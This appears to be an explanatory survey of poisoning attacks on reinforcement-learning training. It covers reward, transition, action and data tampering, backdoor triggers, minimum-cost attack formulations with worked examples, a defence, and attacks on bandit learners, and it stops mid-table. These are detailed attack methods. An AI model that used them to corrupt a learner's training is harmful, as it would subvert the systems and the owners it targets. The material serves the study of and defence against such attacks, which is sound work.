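# Attacks on the Training of Reinforcement-Learning Agents: What Has Been Shown

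## How an agent learns from reward, and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that have brought higher scores. Engineers have used it to train programs that play video games and Go, control robots, steer vehicles and manage investments. The agent learns about the task only from the scores and from what it observes, so anyone who can alter either during training can change what it learns. Researchers call this a training-time attack, or poisoning. "The learner" means the agent under attack together with the algorithm that updates it.

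### The learning loop

For example, suppose a small robot can be in one of two places, a hall or a charging dock. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other place. Its owner wants it parked at the dock, so staying at the dock earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: the states (hall and dock), the actions (stay and move), a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of arriving in each state after each action. For this robot, those chances are all 0 or 1, because moving always works. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

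Most versions of the model also have a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later, and staying at the dock for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. For the policy "go to the dock and stay there", the Q-values are:

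| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Dock | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

In both rows, the policy's action already has the higher Q-value. The policy is therefore optimal, meaning that no other policy can do better.

A learner starts without the table, and Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, builds it up by repetition. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learner must also explore by trying actions that look inferior, or it might never find the dock. The update does not check whether the reward or the next state is genuine. A false reward at the dock shifts the estimates for the dock, and the error then spreads to the estimate for moving there from the hall.

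An online learner gathers experience by acting in the environment. Theorists judge it by its regret, the gap between what the best policy would have earned and what the learner earned. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, write regret as ρ*·T − (r₀ + … + r₍T−1₎), where ρ* is the best achievable average reward and T is the number of steps. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average shortfall goes to zero. This guarantee concerns the rewards the learner actually receives, so if an attacker supplies false rewards that stay consistent over time, a no-regret learner will become very good at collecting them.

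An offline learner works from a fixed dataset, each row of which records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Somebody else's behaviour produced the rows, and the learner cannot go back to the environment to test them. (Rakhsha and colleagues also use "offline" for an agent that receives a complete description of the MDP and only has to compute the best policy.)

The simplest online problem is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with a single state. The name comes from slot machines. Pulling an arm gives a reward but doesn't change the state, so the learner doesn't have to plan ahead and only needs to find the arm with the highest average reward. News sites use bandit algorithms to choose articles, and advertisers use them to rank adverts. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the feedback loop leaves such systems open to poisoning, for instance through clickbait.

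### Five places to interfere

*Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial on these attacks, writes out one pass through the loop and marks every quantity an attacker could replace. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) took a similar approach, with a self-driving car as its example.

Each step begins with the agent observing its state through sensors, whose readings may differ from the true situation. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a laser that blinds a car's cameras during training. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) assumes a much more limited attacker. A mobile robot has a camera and other sensors such as LiDAR, but the attacker can alter only the camera images, only in a small fraction of the training data, and cannot change the reward function.

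An attacker can also change the action that is executed. In action poisoning, the attacker intercepts the learner's choice and secretly sends a different action to the environment. Suppose the robot at the dock chooses "stay" and the attacker substitutes "move". The robot ends up in the hall with a reward of 0, which is the correct reward for "move", but the learner records both the new location and the reward as results of "stay".

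Transition poisoning changes which state follows an action. Rakhsha and colleagues consider it the more natural threat in some applications. In inventory management, for example, supply and demand drive the changes of state, so someone who can influence the market can influence the transitions. To the two-room robot, an altered transition and a replaced action may look the same, since "stay" leads to the hall in both cases. But an attacker must control the robot's surroundings to alter the transition, and the line between the learner and its motors to replace the action.

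Reward poisoning changes the reward an agent learns from. For example, if a car's reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS, an attacker can change the reward by sending false GPS signals, without breaking into the learner's software.

The last place an attacker can interfere is the stored data. Offline learners start with a dataset, and many online learners keep one too. For example, the deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, saves past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it. An attacker with access to that memory can insert invented steps or modify real ones.

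The plausible attacker depends on the channel. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a dishonest developer who releases a simulator for training robots. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take in actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the reward. The developer can therefore interfere with what an action does but cannot see or alter the reward. The paper calls this an inner-loop attack, because the attacker must choose each change during the step, before seeing its result. An outer-loop attacker edits the stored data afterwards, with whole episodes in view. This is easier to do well but often requires malware with direct access to the training machine's memory.

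### Training time and test time

All of these are attacks on training if they occur while the policy is still changing. A test-time attack happens after training and does not change the policy. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for machine learning as a whole, where poisoning happens during training and "evasion" feeds misleading inputs to a finished model.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a pure case of evasion. The attacker shows the agent a false state within a fixed distance of the true one. The environment still moves on from the true state and gives the true reward, so any lost reward comes from bad choices the agent makes on false information. In the robot example, a tampered sensor reports "dock" while the robot is in the hall, so the robot stays there. Once the sensor is repaired,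 the robot drives to the dock, because its policy never changed. After a successful training-time attack, the robot would avoid the dock even with every sensor working and the attacker gone.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a hidden behaviour into the agent and later presents the trigger, the signal that sets it off. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data.

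### Knowledge, goals and costs

Papers on poisoning often describe an attacker as white-box or black-box, but these terms can mislead because they don't separate knowledge of the environment (its rewards and transitions) from knowledge of the learner (its algorithm, parameters and current estimates). The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' work, for example, knows the whole original MDP but nothing about the learner's algorithm, beyond the assumption that it is competent. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, a setting they consider often unrealistic but useful for measuring the worst case.

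The attacker's options depend on what they know about the learner. An attacker who knows only the environment can set up a false one, keep it fixed, and wait for the learner to adapt. The tutorial calls this open-loop control; it works on any reasonable learner but can be slow. An adaptive attack tracks the learner's internal state, such as its table of Q-values, and adjusts the poisoning at each step. This can be much faster, but the constantly changing rewards may make the tampering easier to detect. An algorithm-specific attack uses the update or exploration rule of one learning algorithm, so the attacker must know which algorithm the victim runs.

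The attacker may want the learner to adopt one chosen policy, the target policy, or may only want it to perform badly. A crude way to get bad performance is to flip the sign of every reward, which makes the worst policy look like the best to the learner. The tutorial treats this second goal as a looser version of the first, in which any policy whose value falls below some threshold is an acceptable target. A backdoor is also a target policy, but it matches the optimal policy until the trigger appears. Demontis and colleagues distinguish backdoors from a similar attack that makes the learner misbehave in rare situations that arise without the attacker's help. A backdoor might make a car misread a stop sign when someone has put a yellow sticker on it, while the other attack might make the car go astray whenever it crosses a yellow car, which can happen in ordinary traffic.

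Comparisons between papers go wrong most easily on attack cost. Suppose the target policy is for the robot to stay in the hall, and to leave the dock whenever it is there. One attack adds 2 to the reward for staying in the hall, which makes staying there worth 20, more than the robot can earn at the dock. Another attack leaves the rewards of the target actions unchanged and lowers the others, so that staying at the dock earns −1 instead of 1 and moving from the hall to the dock earns −1 instead of 0. The target policy then earns 0 at every step, and each departure from it earns −1.

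The first attack makes the smaller total change to the table of rewards, 2 against 3. Over the course of training, though, it changes more, because the attacker has to give the false reward of 2 at every step for as long as the robot obeys. The second attacker alters a reward only when the robot strays, which a no-regret learner does in a shrinking share of steps. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore use different measures for the two settings. For an agent that plans from a complete MDP, they consider the largest single change the most suitable measure. For an online learner, they average the changes over the T steps and separately track AvgMiss, the fraction of steps on which the learner departs from the target policy. They count an attack as successful if AvgMiss goes to zero.

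Other attackers measure how many actions they replaced, or what share of the training states carried a trigger. A figure of "1%" means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

### Why relabelling is not enough

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer, and the simplest way to poison it is to change the answers. The same attack works on behaviour cloning, in which an agent learns by copying demonstrations. The agent takes a log of states s₁, s₂, … and a demonstrator's actions a₁, a₂, …, and picks the policy π that makes those actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). If an attacker replaces every recorded action with the one their target policy would take, the policy that best fits the log is the target policy.

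Most reinforcement learners do not work this way. An online learner collects its own data as it trains, so there are no recorded answers to alter beforehand. An offline learner uses a log, but it treats the action in each row as the cause of a reward and doesn't assume the action was a good one. Suppose the attacker adds a thousand accurate rows to the robot's dataset in which it leaves the dock. A learner that copies the logged actions will now leave the dock, because most of the rows do. A Q-learner will get a more accurate estimate of the value of leaving, which is still 8.1, compared with 10 for staying.

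Relabelling existing rows disturbs a reward-maximiser, but the attacker can't count on the result. If the attacker changes "stay" to "move" in the dock rows, the reward of 1 is now attached to "move", so moving looks better than it is. But staying now has no data behind it, so the result also depends on how the algorithm values actions that don't appear in the data. To install a target policy dependably, the attacker has to make it the policy that earns the most reward in the environment as the learner experiences it.

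### From teaching to attack

The idea of changing rewards to make a chosen policy the best one began as a way to help. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) gave the examples of parents who want their child to come home from school, a teacher who hands out gold stars and a firm that offers discounts. In each case, an "interested party" cannot dictate what the agent does but can add incentives. The party chooses a bonus Δ(s) for each state, and the agent plans with R + Δ in place of its own reward R. No bonus may be negative, which rules out punishment, and the expected total of the bonuses must stay within a budget.

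In their simulation, a child likes the park and dislikes the road, and the parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping at the park. Finding the bonuses, within a set limit, that induce the best behaviour for the parents is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Zhang and Parkes showed this by encoding the knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

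The task is much easier if the interested party already knows which policy it wants. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) solves that version with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. It requires the agent to prefer the target policy by some small margin ε, because an agent facing a tie may choose the wrong policy. A footnote uses an MDP just like the robot's. If rewards depend only on the state, no reward function can make "stay, wherever you are" strictly best, because staying in the hall would require the hall to be worth more than the dock, and staying at the dock would require the opposite. If rewards can also depend on the action, every policy has some reward function that makes it strictly best. An attacker who can set a reward for each action can therefore make more policies strictly best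 than one who can only mark places as good or bad.

Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, developed the version with a chosen target policy and tested it on a simulated advertising network. They also studied the case where the interested party does not know what the agent values and must infer it from the agent's responses to incentives.

Rakhsha and colleagues included Zhang and Parkes's 2008 work in their survey of earlier research on reward poisoning. The mathematics is almost the same, but the situation is different. A child rewarded with extra television time really gets it and prefers the new arrangement, whereas a poisoned learner receives numbers that no longer measure what its owner wanted. Zhang and Parkes also assumed that the agent can already plan perfectly. They left agents that are still learning, the subject of most research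 on attacks, to future work.

Designers also alter their own agents' rewards, usually to speed up learning, and this practice, called reward shaping, shows which alterations are harmless. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name, gives a simple example of shaping that fails. A bicycle must travel along a row of states to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back still gives −1, so the bicycle can gain 1 per round trip indefinitely by going back and forth, without ever reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards its goal, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the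 start.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the repair. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If the agent gains reward by going forward, it loses that reward by going back. The intermediate potentials cancel along any path, so every Q-value in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). If the robot's dock has potential 5 and the hall has potential 0, the Q-values at the dock drop from 10 and 8.1 to 5 and 3.1, and staying is still better.

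An attacker who could make only changes of this form could never alter the optimal policy, however large the changes. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the environment, one cannot rule out that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, will make a worse policy look optimal. Even a tiny change of another kind can alter the optimal policy if two policies were nearly equal to begin with, so the size of a change alone is a poor guide to its harm.

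### Proofs, simulations and reports from the field

Evidence about poisoning comes in three forms, the first of which is proof. A proof applies only to environments and learners that meet its assumptions, but it covers all of them, including ones nobody has built. Rakhsha and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows the whole MDP, and their online results require a learner with a no-regret guarantee, which a neural network trained on camera images generally lacks.

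Researchers can test such networks in simulation. These tests show that a given attack changed a given algorithm on a given task, but the researchers run both the attack and the training, and they give the attacker whatever access the experiment requires. That remains true when the trained policy later controls a physical robot, as in the work of Rathbun and colleagues. A failed attack in simulation is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better attack may exist. NIST similarly complains that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, not because anyone has proved them secure.

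A report from a system in use can show that somebody outside the laboratory obtained the access and used it, which the other two only assume. It rarely includes an untampered copy of the same learner for comparison, so it is usually weaker evidence of how much of the resulting behaviour the tampering caused.

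## Proofs that a known environment can be altered to teach any policy

An attacker who knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm can use open-loop control, giving the learner rewards and next states from a false MDP in which the target policy is optimal. This works for every target policy only if such an MDP always exists, and the attacker must change the feedback more when that MDP has to differ more from the real one.

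### Working backwards from the values

When the attacker can change rewards, a suitable MDP always exists, because rewards and optimal Q-values determine each other. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[max Q(s′,·)], where E averages over the possible next states s′. For given rewards, this equation has exactly one solution. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most d, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same and the discount γ, which is below 1, shrinks the rest. This step leaves solutions unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which is impossible.

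In the other direction, one only has to rearrange the equation:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,·)].

Every table of Q-values therefore corresponds to exactly one table of rewards. The attacker can choose any Q-values that lead the agent to follow the target policy, then compute the rewards that produce them.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use this map to prove that every target policy is reachable. They give the target action in each state a positive Q-value ε and every other action a Q-value of 0. The highest Q-value in every state is then ε, so the map gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for all others. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. The attacker must be able to assign different rewards to different actions in the same state. A cap on the size of each reward change can also make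 some target policies unreachable.

These rewards don't depend on the transition probabilities, so an attacker who can overwrite every reward could use them without knowing anything about the environment. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* therefore goes too far in stating that targeted attacks are impossible without knowing the MDP. Knowing the environment lets an attacker change less, which matters because overwriting everything is conspicuous. Most of the theory concerns attackers who want to change as little as possible.

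### The cheapest poisoned dataset

The victim in Ma and colleagues' main result is an offline learner that builds a model. It estimates each transition probability by counting rows in its dataset, estimates each reward by averaging, and then computes the best policy for the estimated MDP. The attacker can read the dataset, knows how the learner makes its estimates, and may change the recorded rewards but nothing else. Writing r⁰ for the original list of rewards, r for the poisoned list, R̂ and P̂ for the learner's estimates and π† for the target policy, the attacker minimises the size of r − r⁰ subject to three conditions:

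- R̂(s,a) is the average poisoned reward over the rows with state s and action a.
- Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) Q(s′, π†(s′)), summing over next states s′.
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than the target action.

The second condition is the Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by the target action's Q-value. The attacker can make this replacement because the third condition guarantees that the target action has the highest Q-value. All the conditions are then linear and the problem is a convex program, which standard software can solve without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

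The margin ε rules out ties, as it did for Zhang and Parkes, and also ensures that there is a smallest alteration that works. If the target action only had to be strictly better, the attacker could always narrow the gap a little further with a smaller alteration, so there would be no minimum. With the margin, the attack may alter the environment slightly more than necessary.

The smallest example in the paper has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns 1 in either state and moving earns 0. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and moving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The dataset has four rows, one for each action in each state, and the attacker wants the agent always to move, with ε = 1. The program returns these rewards:

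| State and action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Q-value before | Q-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| A, move | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B, move | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

All four rewards flip. The size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

Ma and colleagues also bound the cost in advance. Let Δ(ε) be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's original Q-value falls short of its best rival's, plus ε (or zero, if the target already leads everywhere by the margin). Let T be the number of rows and n the number of rows for the rarest combination of state and action. If the attacker measures cost by the p-norm, where p = 1 adds up the changes, p = 2 takes the root of the summed squares and p = ∞ takes the largest change, then

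½(1 − γ) Δ(ε) n^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) Δ(ε) T^(1/p).

In the example, Δ(1) = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, n = 1, T = 4 and p = 2. The lower bound is ½ × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.1 and the upper bound is ½ × 1.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.8. The true cost, 2, lies between them, but even in this very simple problem the upper bound is 38 times the lower. The bounds get looser as γ approaches 1, since the ratio (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. They are mainly useful for showing that the cost depends on how bad the target policy looked before the attack, which an attacker can calculate directly from the clean data.

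For comparison, Ma and colleagues applied potential-based reward shaping to the four rows, with each state's optimal value as its potential. This lowers every reward by 1, so the change also has size 2, and "stay" remains the best action.

They tested the attack in two grid worlds. In the first, the agent loses 1 for each white cell it enters and 10 for each grey one, and gains 2 on reaching the goal. The attacker wanted it to take a route through grey cells. The attack succeeded with a change to the rewards of norm 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. When the attacker minimised the sum of the changes instead, it only had to add 3.27 to the reward for the action "go up" at the goal. The agent stays at the goal for ever once it arrives and can collect that reward at every step, so crossing two grey cells to get there sooner becomes worthwhile. In the second grid, the attacker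 made the agent pass a nearby goal worth 1 and go to a more distant one worth 2. The change had norm 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards.

The last experiment attacked a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with a quadratic loss whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control. The learner saw 400 steps of a simulated vehicle pushed at random, from which it should have learned to drive to the point (0, 0). After poisoning, it learned to drive close to (0, 1). The change to the rewards had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, or a typical change of about 0.04 to rewards of typical size 5.6. A sparser version of the attack changed only 10 of the 400 rewards. In this setting, the attacker cannot teach every policy, because the learner can only produce controllers that are optimal for some quadratic loss.

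### Average reward and neighbouring policies

Some tasks, such as restocking a warehouse, go on indefinitely, and there is no obvious reason to count next month's performance for less than today's. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore consider learners that maximise ρ, the long-run average reward per step. Without a discount, the shrinking argument behind the reward–Q-value map no longer works, so they assume instead that the MDP is ergodic, which here means that every policy keeps returning to every state. The two-room robot's MDP is not ergodic, because under the policy "stay, wherever you are" the robot never reaches the other room. It would be ergodic if the robot's wheels occasionally slipped and carried it next door.

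The attacker wants the target policy's average reward to exceed every other policy's by at least ε. With two actions and 100 states, there are about 10³⁰ other policies, too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target's 100 neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state.

They first show that if the target beats all its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state, it must be the unique best policy. Take any rival that differs from the target in several states. The target's lead over the rival is a weighted sum of contributions from those states, so at least one contribution is positive, and switching that state back to the target action doesn't lower the rival's average. Repeating this leaves a policy that differs from the target in only one state. Every rival therefore scores no higher than some neighbour, and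 since the target beats its neighbours by ε, it beats every rival by at least ε.

The cost of an attack on rewards also depends on the neighbours. For each non-target action a in state s, let

χ(s,a) = (ρ of the neighbour − ρ of the target + ε) / μ(s),

or zero if this is negative, where μ(s) is the share of its time that the neighbour spends in s. The numerator is the lead the attacker has to remove, measured per step, and dividing by μ(s) turns it into a change per visit. If the numerator is 0.1 and the neighbour spends a fifth of its time in s, the attacker must take 0.5 off the reward. Subtracting χ(s,a) from the reward of every non-target action always works, which proves that the attack is feasible and gives an upper bound on its cost.

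The lower bound is α/2 times the largest χ, where α measures how much the possible next states of any two state–action pairs overlap. In the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues use for their tests, an action succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves the agent to a random state, so α is 0.1 and the lower bound is a twentieth of the largest χ. If two actions lead to entirely different states, α is zero, which makes the lower bound zero and therefore uninformative.

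### Why transitions are harder to poison

An attacker who can change only the transitions may be unable to succeed. In the robot example, suppose the target policy is to stay in the hall and leave the dock. Both target actions give a reward of 0, so the target policy earns 0 wherever the attacker makes those actions lead. Staying at the dock gives a reward of 1 at least once, so no change to the transitions can make the target the unique best policy, though a modest change to the rewards would.

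An attack on rewards can lower the reward for a wrong action as far as necessary, whereas an attack on transitions can only send the agent to the worst state the environment already contains. If every state and action gives the same reward, no state is worse than any other, so an attack on transitions cannot work. Rakhsha and colleagues build an attack that leaves the target actions alone and makes the wrong ones lead, with high probability, to the state with the lowest value under the target policy. The attack is guaranteed to work if, for every wrong action that still needs correcting, the resulting loss is at least ε(1 + D). Here ε is the amount by which a wrong action must lower the agent's average reward, and D is the largest expected number of steps from any state to another under the target policy. The condition is harder to meet when D is large, because an agent sent far away takes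 longer to return and repeat its mistake, so each mistake must cause a larger loss to lower the average by ε.

Finding the smallest attack is also harder when the attacker changes transitions instead of rewards. When only rewards change, the attacker can compute in advance how often each policy visits each state. Changing the transitions changes those frequencies too, so the optimization problem contains products of unknown transitions and unknown frequencies and is no longer convex. For a chain of 100 states, Rakhsha and colleagues solved the reward problem in 0.8 seconds, while an approximate search for the transition attack took 157 seconds. In the four-state chain, the transition attack became infeasible once ε exceeded 0.85, while the reward attack remained possible but required larger changes.

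*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), a journal extension of the same work, lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together and also covers discounted rewards. The attacker assigns a weight to each kind of change, and the attack is measured by the weighted total. To bound this total, the paper uses an attack that first redirects wrong actions away from high-value states, for as long as this lowers the actions' value with less weighted change than cutting rewards would. It then cuts rewards to close any remaining gap. Because the attacker can change rewards, the combined attack is always feasible. In simulations, it could require much less weighted change than altering rewards or transitions alone, but it took 273 seconds to compute for 100 states.

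### Paying only for mistakes

For attacks on an online learner, Rakhsha and colleagues also require that the target actions keep their true rewards and transitions. Like the second attacker in the robot example, the attacker then alters rewards or transitions only when the learner departs from the target policy.

The theorem puts a limit on how often that happens. Choosing a wrong action costs the learner reward in the false MDP, so its regret there limits how many wrong actions it can take. Over T steps, the expected share off target is at most K/T, where

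K = (μ_max/ε) × (expected regret + 2 max|V|).

Here μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, and max|V| is the largest absolute state value under the target policy. For an attack on rewards, the average change per step is at most K/T times the largest χ. If regret grows like √T, both averages shrink like 1/√T, although the total change made by the attacker keeps growing. A smaller margin ε allows smaller changes but makes the learner slower to distinguish the target policy from other policies.

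The restriction also simplifies the mathematics. With the target actions fixed, the attacker knows how often the target policy visits each state, and the transition problem splits into small convex problems, one for each wrong action. Solving these for the 100-state chain took 1.2 seconds. Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on UCRL, an algorithm with a proven regret bound, without using knowledge of how it works. Both averages fell towards zero. When they used the unrestricted attacks instead, the total size of the attacker's changes grew in proportion to time.

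The theorem's result that average tampering falls towards zero depends on the learner's guarantee. In the journal extension, Rakhsha and colleagues also attacked Q-learning with a constant exploration rate of 0.001. The share of wrong actions and the average amount of tampering fell at first and then levelled off, because this learner never stops trying other actions and the attacker has to falsify the result each time. Many practical learners explore in this way, so attacking them requires a small amount of tampering indefinitely.

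### False costs at a reservoir

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study a Q-learning agent that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and whose cost signal an attacker has falsified. They prove that if the false cost is bounded and always the same for the same state and action, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values of the false problem. They call such attacks "stealthy", but the proof only needs the attacks to be consistent and doesn't show that an owner would fail to notice them.

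Huang and Zhu also give a lower limit on how small a successful falsification can be. With discount factor β, changing each cost by at most x moves the learned Q-values by at most x/(1 − β), the same inequality that underlies Ma and colleagues' lower bound. So if the original Q-values are at least D away from every table that favours the target policy, an attacker who changes each cost by less than (1 − β)D will fail. Huang and Zhu call this range of changes the robust region.

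Their example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and one valve that the agent opens or shuts. The best policy opens the valve at the high and middle levels and shuts it at the low level. The attacker wants it shut at the high level as well, so that the reservoir overflows. With β = 0.8, D is 17.66 and the robust region extends to 0.2 × 17.66 = 3.532. The guarantee is sound but very cautious, since solving the example exactly shows that an attacker free to alter every cost would have to change at least one of them by 17.66, five times the guaranteed minimum.

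Huang and Zhu also show that the attack succeeds exactly when the false cost of each wrong action exceeds what the agent would save by taking that action once and then following the target policy. This is Ma and colleagues' third condition without the margin. An attacker can use it to find the smallest falsification that works by convex programming.

An attacker may not need access to every state, either. Suppose the target policy shuts the valve at the high level and opens it at the other two. The attacker can teach it by falsifying only the costs at the high level, whatever the true costs elsewhere. If a full reservoir appears costly enough, the agent will open the valve at the lower levels to avoid filling it. The attacker then only has to make shutting the valve appear less costly than opening it when the reservoir is full. An owner who found the valve open at low water and checked the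 costs recorded there would find them accurate.

### What the proofs take for granted

All the minimum-cost attacks assume that the attacker knows the environment, or at least the learner's estimate of it. Rakhsha and colleagues call this assumption standard in the literature. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) objects that the dynamics of many real environments are hard to know, but *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) still defines its criterion for a successful attack in terms of a white-box attacker.

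Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, show one way to relax it. They extend Ma and colleagues' program to cover next states as well as rewards, and estimate the unknown transition probabilities from the learner's experience as it trains. Their attacker only needs to know which states can follow each action. With a chosen probability, the attacker replaces the true next state with a random one from that set. This is less precise than sending the agent to the worst available state. It also has no effect in a deterministic environment, where only one state can follow each action, so there the attacker has to rely on changing rewards. Li and colleagues tested the method in a maze.

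Ma and colleagues also need full coverage, meaning that every action appears at least once in every state, because otherwise the learner has no reward estimate for the attacker to manipulate. Four rows are enough for two states and two actions, but a log of human driving will contain almost no examples of steering into a wall. When actions are missing from the data, the outcome depends on how the learner handles them, which the theorem doesn't cover. Rakhsha and colleagues' ergodicity assumption serves a similar purpose by ensuring that every state affects the average.

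Finally, the learner trusts the rewards it receives. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study a learner that suspects an attack and infers how the attacker behaved. An attacker who minimises the changes has no reason to push any rival policy more than ε below the target. The attacker therefore probably intervened where a rival is exactly ε below it, and from this the learner can work out in which directions the rewards may have moved, though not how far. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case, across all the true rewards consistent with what it observes. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the poisoned ones.

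In the four-state chain, the target policy scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defended learner 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The defence removed most of the damage but did not restore normal performance. The defence also needs an upper limit on the attacker's ε, and in some environments the defended policy can do worse than the target policy in the worst case.

The guarantee applies only to attackers who try to change the rewards as little as possible. An attacker who replaces every reward with (1 − γ)ε or −γε leaves the learner nothing from which to infer the original task, although a reward signal with only two values would look odd in most applications.

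## Proofs of attacks built for one learning algorithm

An open-loop attacker has to wait for the learner to adapt. How the learner explores determines how long that takes and how many mistakes it makes for which the attacker has to falsify the reward. An attacker who knows the exploration rule can calculate which false reward will keep the learner away from an action for longest, and can often get the same result with much less tampering. Most of the proofs concern bandits, where the calculations are simplest.

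### How bandit learners explore

A bandit learner records each arm's average reward so far and number of pulls. An ε-greedy learner pulls the arm with the highest average, but with probability ε it picks an arm at random. Designers often let ε shrink over time, for example as cK/t in round t, where K is the number of arms and c is a constant. With this schedule, the learner explores about cK log T times over T rounds. Log T grows slowly, doubling from 6.9 to 13.8 as T goes from a thousand to a million.

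An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner doesn't explore at random. It adds a bonus to the average of each arm it has not tried much, and pulls the arm with the highest total of

average reward + 3σ√(log t / N),

where N is the number of times it has pulled that arm and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bonus shrinks when the learner pulls the arm and creeps up while the learner ignores it, so every arm eventually gets another try. If an arm's average is g below the leader's, that try comes at around round exp(Ng²/9σ²). Doubling the shortfall therefore multiplies the exponent by four, which is why a UCB learner is so easy to keep away from an arm.

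### Lowering the rivals

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulled and the resulting reward, and can change that reward by any amount before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pull a target arm in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds. The attack cost is the total size of the changes.

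An attacker who knew every arm's true average reward could use what Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack. Whenever the learner pulls an arm that is better than the target, the attacker subtracts enough from the reward to bring that arm's average slightly below the target's. The target then appears to the learner to be the best arm. A learner whose regret grows like log T will pull the other arms only about log T times, and the attacker changes rewards only on those pulls, so the total amount subtracted is at most a constant times log T, written O(log T).

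The attacker could instead raise the rewards of the target arm. As in the robot example, the attacker then has to change the reward every time the learner chooses that arm, so the total change grows in proportion to T.

Suppose a news site runs UCB for ten million rounds to choose between two articles. Article A earns 1.0 on average and article B earns 0.9, the noise σ is 0.1, and the attacker wants the site to show B. Adding 0.2 to B's rewards or subtracting 0.2 from A's puts B ahead by 0.1. Either way, the learner keeps trying A until A's bonus shrinks to 0.1, which takes about 145 pulls because log T is 16.1.

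| Attack | Change | Times needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
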